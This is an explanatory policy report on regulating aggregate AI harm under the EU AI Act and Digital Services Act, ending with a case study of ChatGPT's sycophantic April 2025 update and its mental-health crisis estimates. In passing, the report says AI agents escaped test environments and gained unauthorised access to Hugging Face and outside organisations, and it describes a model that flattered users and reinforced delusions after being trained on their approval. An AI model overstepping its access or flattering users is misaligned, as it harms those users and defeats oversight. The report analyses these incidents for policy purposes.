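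Reaching one of these tiers triggers consequences, and the tiers are more demanding than many of the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. However, each company writes its own tiers, so the AI Office can't add them up or easily compare them. The Code lists reach as something that can make a risk worse, and wider user access as a possible reason for new tests, but it gives no number for either.

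Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed, although Meta declined in 2025. Companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do.

Article 72 comes closer to measuring AI in use. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. According to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, one purpose is to catch risks from systems that keep learning after release. If lenders shared their data, the maker of the lending copilot described earlier might notice a pattern of refusals across them.

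Nobody will know for a while how well this works, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a uniform monitoring plan, so that companies can adapt their plans to their own organisation. This will make data from different providers harder to combine.

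### Alerts, orders and reviews

The Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with facts and reasons, when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to. Article 90 doesn't require it to explain publicly why it hasn't acted on an alert, whereas a central bank must explain publicly why it has departed from the Basel buffer guide.

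Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk about which an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

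This power is strong against one company but would be awkward to use against the combined harm from several companies' models. If ten models each contributed a tenth of some harm, the Commission would have to build ten cases, and the evidence in each might look too weak to justify an order. A recall also can't retrieve copies of a model whose weights are already public.

Article 112 is the only provision discussed here that covers the whole Act, and it requires reviews on a fixed schedule. Every year the Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By 2 August 2028 it must assess whether the AI Office has enough power and money, and by 2 August 2029, then every four years, it must evaluate the entire Act. It must also report on enforcement by August 2031. The four-yearly reports on supervision, which begin in 2028, must examine, among other things, the resources of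 national authorities, the fines they impose, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. Officials can count or list all of these, but none of them measures harm.

A quantity that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in four years. The Commission can propose changes sooner if it thinks they are necessary, but the 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though lawmakers treated it as urgent.

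### The first months of enforcement

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes that providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Shortly before the powers took effect, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had stayed silent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

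The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers and were about safety, copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

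Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*, probably in part because the agents were being tested. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 also covers risks that arise during a model's development.

On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed an American report, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month. If it does so that month, the case will start about five months after the Hugging Face break-in, and any correction will come later. Disclosures by two companies prompted this process, and no rule sets the number of break-ins, across all developers, that would oblige the Commission to act.

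### Four levels of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down through the connections between its parts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act uses the term too narrowly. They identify systemic risk by four features: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and connections through which failures spread. They also distinguish four levels at which it can arise.

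At the single-model level, many organisations rely on the same model, so one bias spreads through hiring, lending and content moderation together. At the multi-model level, different models fail at the same time because their developers used similar data or designs. Trading systems might all sell in the same crisis, for example. The third level combines a model with a large platform, as when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X. The fourth combines a model with a public or financial institution. For example, police software trained on biased records can send patrols to the same neighbourhoods year after year.

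At the single-model level, the Act covers models that are big enough. At the platform level, the 2026 amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large platforms. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards are in place. The rules for high-risk systems will cover many institutions, but they will apply to each system separately. The main gap is at the multi-model level, where the Act has no procedure for checking whether the models that Europe depends on would fail together.

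Much of Hacker and colleagues' criticism concerns the word "specific" in the definition, for which they consider three readings. If it refers to a category of risk, such as cyberattacks, almost no risk qualifies, because older models pose risks in the same categories. If it refers to abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, nearly every risk qualifies. They reluctantly conclude that the law intends a middle reading, in which a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. A risk that is high but equal in all models then doesn't count. A model can even drop out of the class because a rival releases a better one, although its own users and dangers stay the same.

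They test the Act on three harms. They think large-scale discrimination qualifies, though they admit studies disagree about whether bigger models are more biased. They think environmental damage also qualifies, because advanced models use more energy. False statements by chatbots may well not qualify, because error rates fall as models improve. One study they cite found error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models.

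The last case most clearly shows why a total can differ from a test result. If the error rate falls from 40% to 29% while use grows tenfold, people receive more than seven times as many false statements, but a test of the newer model would record only the improvement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has no "most advanced" condition, and Hacker and colleagues think it defines systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

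Under their own framework, all three harms are systemic. The framework excludes isolated errors but sets no threshold for the number of errors or the share of a population affected, so a regulator would have to add numbers before using it as a trigger. Their main legal proposal, which is easier to adopt, is to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and to set out separately which companies have extra duties. Computation could still determine which companies those are.

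### Capability gained outside the model

The compute threshold also assumes that training determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is becoming less true because of what they call non-model gains. They describe three main kinds.

More computation during use can improve a model's performance. The model can produce many answers to a question, combine them and check the result. With such a technique, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. By the rule of thumb above, training Qwen3-4B took less than a tenth of the computation specified by the EU threshold.

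Another comes from tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, act and check its work. Google's Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and the model found a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group built a complex system for cyberattacks around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it for almost nothing.

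The effect of the remaining kind, restricted assets such as classified data or government test facilities, is hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. On such a task, a model trained with 10^24 operations and specialised data would perform like one trained with 10^27 operations without it.

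None of these gains adds to the training computation that counts towards the Act's threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and writing a scaffold uses none. This gap in coverage is smaller for models already above the threshold, because the Code calls for developers to test them with the tools and extra computation that real users or attackers might have. A small model with a good scaffold can escape both the classification and the tests.

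Goemans and colleagues propose several additions to rules for models. Developers would retest released models when new techniques appear, and would forecast how much others could improve them. Companies whose products make a model much more capable would run their own safety tests, though it is hard to identify the few that matter among so many. Oversight of the developer as an organisation would cover its committees, incentives and internal reporting. AI agents would carry identifiers and have limits on what they can access. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and look for suspicious surges in computation, if they can do so without violating privacy and can tell misuse from ordinary heavy use. Society would also prepare for failures, for example by having makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

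Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share some of its responsibility with customers and cloud companies under these proposals. They openly acknowledge the obstacles, and they would keep the developers' duties. Their proposals would give regulators more sources of information, but only monitoring cloud computing offers an obvious way to measure a total. They also discuss "diffusion", the combined effect of AI systems that millions of people use and that interact with one another. They write that it is difficult even to establish the current state of diffusion.

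### The case for regulating the model

Few organisations have the money and hardware to train a model with 10^25 operations, so a regulator can find the models that reach this threshold. This is why the AI Office could begin by writing to a few dozen companies. Hacker and colleagues object to the Act's definition but accept that a clear numerical threshold can spare small firms and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of harm.

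Each model also has a provider, which holds the test results, can usually change or withdraw the model, and can pay a fine. No single party has that role for an effect added up across many companies. If 500 companies together remove a tenth of a country's jobs, a labour ministry can measure the loss precisely but has no single company to send an order to.

An even stronger argument is that an indicator of harm cannot rise until people have been harmed. That may be acceptable for job losses, because the first few per cent give warning of the rest. But if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, the count could stay at zero until a catastrophe, and any trigger based on it would come too late. Even an imperfect test of what the model can do might give warning in time.

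Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that tools achieve little without a good model. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, so on this view controlling those models would still control most of the danger. They answer that as cheap models improve, more people can do serious harm with them, even if the best models remain ahead. How much this weakens the case for making the model the unit of regulation depends on the danger. A developer's lead over open models may keep the most demanding attacks out of reach for a time, but it does not prevent fraud or automated harassment, for which an older model is good enough.

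The two approaches also need some of the same data. Providers identified by the compute threshold know how many people use their models through their own services and how many tokens those services process, but the AI Act does not require them to publish either figure.

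## The EU Digital Services Act: duties that begin at 45 million users

An older EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, does require online platforms and search engines to publish their number of EU users every six months. The largest have extra duties. Lawmakers had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, but the list of very large services has included ChatGPT since August 2026.

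### From a user count to a fine

The extra duties begin at 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The figure is a six-month average, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes, so one busy month makes little difference. The European Commission designates a service that reaches the threshold as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine", and the company then has four months to comply.

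Companies count their own users, and the result depends on whom they include. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells other merchants' goods alongside its own, counted about 31 million users toward the threshold. The Commission counted all 83 million. Zalando lost its court challenge to its designation in September 2025 and has appealed, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's summary of the law. Amazon has also lost a challenge to its designation and appealed.

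A designated company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA lists four groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health and to minors. The company must then mitigate the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

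The company chooses and pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met its duties. If the auditor finds faults, the company must correct them and document how, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data from the service.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open formal proceedings, issue preliminary findings and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (about 22 days' revenue). As under the AI Act, a company can offer binding commitments instead. Banning a service is much harder, because a court has to be involved and the company must, as Peers describes it, have essentially refused to remove illegal content.

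These duties begin at 45 million users, but the law sets no maximum amount of harm. A platform with 46 million users has the same duties as one with 400 million, whereas a bank's capital buffer grows with the credit gap. Suppose a service with 40 million users seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, and another with 160 million harms one in 10,000. The smaller service harms 40,000 people and the larger one 16,000, but only the larger one has the extra duties. The threshold is still a sensible way to choose whom to supervise first, because officials can count users before they know anything about harm, and any fault in a very large service reaches many people.

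### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a new version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators or inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. The Commission worried that the rewards would encourage addictive behaviour, and that children would get them too because TikTok did not seem to check ages effectively.

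On 17 April 2024, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for TikTok Lite (Lacourt, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, 2024). TikTok did not provide one, even after the Commission extended the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the app's rewards programme throughout the EU as an interim measure, which it can order before finishing an investigation. TikTok suspended the programme itself on 24 April. The Commission closed the case on 5 August, 105 days after opening it, by making binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get around the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

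The suspension came a week after the first request. The Commission could move so fast because it only had to show that a document was missing, not measure any harm. TikTok gave up little by withdrawing the feature, which was new and available in just two countries. Nobody established how addictive the rewards were, and they may have been less harmful than the Commission feared. But the burden of proof was on the company that wanted to make the change, whereas in Canada it had been on those who wanted to catch fewer cod.

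The process has been much slower for TikTok's main app, which was already in wide use. In February 2024, the Commission opened a case covering the app's recommendations. On 6 November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed can draw vulnerable users into an endless series of videos about sadness or body image. TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but according to the Commission it had not analysed them properly or set appropriate safeguards (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

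### What the published assessments contain

Companies must publish their assessments and audit reports, though they may remove confidential passages. In a typical assessment, the company rates the probability and severity of each risk, lists its safeguards and judges how much risk remains. The auditor gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each legal duty. Neither companies nor auditors have to use a standard set of measurements.

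*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of how platforms moderated content during an election, reviewed the risk assessments of eight platforms. Regulators had issued no guidance on method, and each platform used its own, except that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, shared one. Readers therefore can't assume that a "medium" risk on one platform matches a "medium" risk on another, or add up the ratings to find the risk across all eight.

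A reader also needs a baseline, an earlier measurement made in the same way, to judge whether a platform has become safer. Suppose scammers publish 2 million posts on a platform in one year and 4 million in the next, and the company removes 1 million of them in the first year and 1.5 million in the second. The number of scam posts left online rises from 1 million to 2.5 million, even if the company presents the increase in removals as progress.

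Auditors would struggle to fill these gaps. *Doing Audits Right?* describes the audit rules as ambiguous in several respects, and auditors have no common figure against which to judge whether a company assessed a risk "diligently". The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, reported in July 2026 that outsiders consistently found risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed (Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

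*Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) calls for a defined set of metrics for each risk, measurable targets for the tools that protect users, and independent monitoring of results. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and Rebrean, 2026) proposes a decision tree in which every assessor follows the same steps and records the severity, scope, duration and reversibility of each harm. This would make the judgements easier to trace and compare, though two companies could still answer the same question with different data.

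Some arguments favor leaving the method open. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA lists examples of systemic risk but never defines it. Critics grant that this is flexible, but say it exposes the term's meaning to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues also cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can legitimately model the same risk in incompatible ways and regulators have no principled means of choosing between them. A compulsory metric would also encourage gaming, since a company judged by the number of posts it removes can remove harmless ones. These objections seem stronger against a single score for all risks than against a common measure for one well-defined risk, such as the share of advertisements shown to users that are scams.

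### Enforcement so far

The Commission imposed its first three fines between December 2025 and July 2026. Two recent preliminary findings also concern risk, and the companies can still contest them.

| Company | Case opened | Outcome | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Misleading account badges, poor access to advertising records and research data |
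| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and mitigation |
| TikTok ("For You" feed) | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Inadequate assessment and mitigation |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Inadequate assessment and mitigation |

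*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's breaches were failures of transparency. The paid blue badge exposed users to scams, but the Commission could establish the breaches without estimating how much harm X caused.

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, also broke a procedural duty, but to prove it the Commission needed evidence about the risk itself, so it commissioned a mystery shopping exercise in which an independent organisation tested products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu's own assessment had relied on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated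 how often customers would come across illegal goods. Because the tests covered selected products, they can show that Temu underestimated the risk but not how common illegal goods are across the whole marketplace.

The Commission went further with AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, and found that it had failed to reduce the risk as well as to assess it. Its measurement systems were flawed, it had too few staff, and illegal products stayed online for weeks even after it had detected them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). Sellers could evade checks by listing a product in the wrong category. AliExpress had already made binding commitments on other parts of the case in June 2025, which an outside trustee was to report on every year. Jahangir writes that the Commission still found that these commitments had too few measurable targets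 and too little external verification.

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms must now support their assessments with robust evidence and meaningful metrics. This changes companies' incentives, because a company can be fined for avoiding measuring its own harms. But the DSA sets no rate of illegal products at which a company must act, so the Commission has to argue each case separately.

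The Meta case shows how a company can assess a risk every year without correcting it. EU users of Facebook and Instagram saw scam advertisements billions of times, including some with AI-generated images of public figures appearing to recommend investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta identified this risk in its first four annual reports, that the risk remained largely unchanged over that period, and that Meta failed to learn from experience (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

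The Commission is also slow to act. It fined Temu 19 months after opening the case. Temu then had three months to submit a plan, the Board had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to set a deadline for carrying out the plan. That is two years before the correction has a deadline, so a trigger for any fast-growing harm would have to be set very low.

Chapman doubts that fines alone will change how companies design their products. He points out that Alphabet, Google's parent, takes in $1.3 billion a day, well above the largest DSA fine so far.

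### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. The extra duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

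The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this now that it has web access, but many conversations with it involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate its functions. They regard the search function as covered, but it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

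The uncertainty matters most for harms that arise in conversation. If a user in distress talks to ChatGPT for hours and it never searches the web, it is unclear whether OpenAI has to include that conversation in its assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it, because the law covers a search engine's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover the model to some extent, since its training and design affect which sources it selects, ranks and cites.

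OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT and give vetted researchers access to data. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so requests for internal data will probably matter more there than the right to collect public data.

A chatbot can also come under the DSA as part of a platform the Commission has already designated. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). A companion chatbot that doesn't search the web or publish users' posts might not count as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine, however many people used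 it.

The user count gives regulators a denominator for calculating how often ChatGPT harms its users, at least for search. If one in 10,000 of the reported users were seriously harmed in a month, that would be about 16,000 people. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess such risks but not to publish the rate of harm.

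## ChatGPT in use: a faulty update and the rate of mental-health crises

OpenAI has voluntarily published a few rates of this kind. In October 2025 it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. Six months earlier, it had released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

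About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI regularly retrained the model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to a prompt, OpenAI scored them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

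For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

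Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on stored sets of questions and with a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions. The results generally looked good, and the users liked the model. But the A/B test partly measured the same approval that the training had just begun to reward, so a good result was to be expected. A larger sample would only have measured that approval more precisely.

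Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI decided that their impressions did not outweigh the good numbers. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against it. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measure of whether a new model met this aim.

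The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that the model flattered them excessively and even supported delusions (VentureBeat (2025)). OpenAI monitored the feedback over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. Free users had it back by Tuesday, about five days after the release began, and paying users were due to follow later that day (The Decoder (2025)).

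The correction was fast because one company measured the problem, made the decision and had the old version ready. Ordinary users could also see the fault, which helped. If an update made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over several months, nobody would notice in a weekend. Restoring the old model also doesn't undo decisions people made on the updated model's advice.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even if the A/B test results are good. OpenAI can therefore use its judgement to override the test results, much as a central bank can depart from the Basel buffer guide, although OpenAI doesn't have to explain its decision publicly. It did not name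 a level of sycophancy at which it must stop a release.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

After the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. On 27 October 2025 it published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people in this table assume 800 million weekly users, the figure chief executive Sam Altman gave earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

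| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Claimed fall in poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 80% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added up. In the suicide row, the share of messages also includes implicit signs, which the share of users does not.

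To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, reviewed by outside experts, that describe the signs of each problem and the responses it wants from the model. It then used a detection system to look for those signs in real conversations. It called the results initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them considerably because such conversations are rare. The post gives no margin of error.

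The measured rate depends heavily on the unit. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek emotional support, companionship or similar things (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026)). In a survey cited by epocrates, 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. All of these figures could be correct, so a law that set a limit on "mental-health use" without defining it would be almost meaningless.

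The claimed improvement came from a 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI compared the updated model with the 15 August version (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025)). The company used the same guides to teach the model and to score it, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning what scores well.

The clinicians provided a partial check on this. More than 170 helped OpenAI, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the newer model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. They also judged ChatGPT's answers, not whether the users were in crisis, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the accuracy of the 0.07% or the 0.15%.

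OpenAI published the percentage reduction in the rate of poor responses in real use, but not the rate itself. The reported 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If the 65% figure is right, the number of these conversations would have to nearly triple before users received as many poor responses as before. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026 (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)), an increase of at least 25%, so user growth alone has probably not cancelled out the improvement.

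### False alarms when crises are rare

Suppose that 0.15% of users really are in crisis in a given week. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. (OpenAI's post doesn't give its own error rates, so these are invented.) Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis and 998,500 are not, so the detector flags

1,500 × 90% + 998,500 × 0.5% ≈ 1,350 + 4,990 = 6,340 people,

or 0.63% of users. Only 1,350 of those 6,340, about one in five, are true cases. The detector is right about 99% of users, but there are so many people who aren't in crisis that its few mistakes about them outnumber the cases it catches.

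OpenAI's 0.15% can't be the raw output of a detector like this one, because the false alarms alone would come to 0.5%. Either OpenAI's detector raises fewer false alarms or the company corrected the figure. In its post, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, but doesn't explain how it dealt with them in the estimates.

Suppose a law requires the company to act when the detector flags 0.75% of users. This threshold looks sensitive because it is not far above the current 0.63%.

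| What happens | True rate | True cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.63% |
| Crises double | 0.30% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.77% |
| False alarms rise slightly | 0.15% | 90% | 0.65% | 0.78% |
| Crises stop altogether | 0% | – | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Crises double and the company makes the detector stricter | 0.30% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.28% |

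The number of people in crisis has to almost double before the trigger goes off. A small rise in false alarms also sets it off, as might happen when people discuss a new television drama about suicide. The company can avoid setting off the trigger by making its detector stricter, and it could honestly defend the change, since nearly two thirds of the people flagged would then actually be in crisis. But the detector would miss 40% of the people in crisis, and the flagged rate would fall by more than half even as the true rate doubled.

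A regulator who knows the error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

With the starting figures, this gives (0.634% − 0.5%) / (0.9 − 0.005), which is 0.15% again. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.6%, the same reading corresponds to a true rate of only 0.04%. A regulator who underestimates the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point would then overestimate the number of people in crisis almost fourfold.

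Having people check a sample of the users the detector flags is more reliable. If reviewers read the conversations of 2,000 flagged users and confirm about 21% of them, they can estimate the share of users whom the detector correctly caught to within about a tenth of its value, leaving aside disagreements between reviewers. Finding the cases that the detector missed is much harder. In the example, about one unflagged user in 6,600 is in crisis, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 660,000 randomly chosen unflagged users to find a hundred missed cases.

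A workable rule would therefore use confirmed cases as its trigger, and would require the company to run its old and new detectors side by side for a while whenever it changed them. Even then, trends could be hard to follow, since OpenAI has warned that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

### The privacy cost of checking

These calculations cover only the statistical side of reading people's conversations, but those people may have told ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. OpenAI staff already read some of these conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative for the company to contact. An automated system flags possible self-harm, and trained reviewers look at the case before OpenAI notifies the contact. The group that reads disturbing chats is tiny and can't keep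 up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

Mistakes matter more when a flag leads to action. A statistician can subtract false alarms from a published rate, but an alert about one person goes to a parent, a friend or the police. OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody after one referral, accused of discussing a plan to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. If users come to expect such consequences, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would lower the measured rate without making anyone better off.

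Outsiders can measure use without seeing conversations. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each study about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London then had two weeks to try to identify a user from the results, and failed.

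Because of this privacy protection, the researchers could not read conversations to check Claude's descriptions, so they couldn't measure the false-alarm rate on Claude's own users. Anthropic warns that the method can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation and don't allow "none" as an answer, Claude will name one. The company chose partners it already knew, reviewed the results before sharing them, and withheld or edited descriptions covering 3% to 4% of the conversations, mostly those that explained how users got around its safeguards. It had no say over the researchers' conclusions. Each study used a new sample, so nobody could follow the same users over time.

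### What companies have published since

Only OpenAI can calculate a rate for all its users, so outsiders have had to rely on the figures it releases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on chatbots and psychosis, still used OpenAI's October 2025 percentages in August 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the same percentages to other companies' chatbots to estimate total harm, but notes that this has become riskier as OpenAI's share of chatbot users has fallen from around 80% to around 60%.

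The most thorough outside check so far is a test of the models' behaviour, which the independent evaluator Transluce published in August 2026. It covered 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. This supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. But Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were harmed. Transluce also released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and a template of its agreements with the companies.

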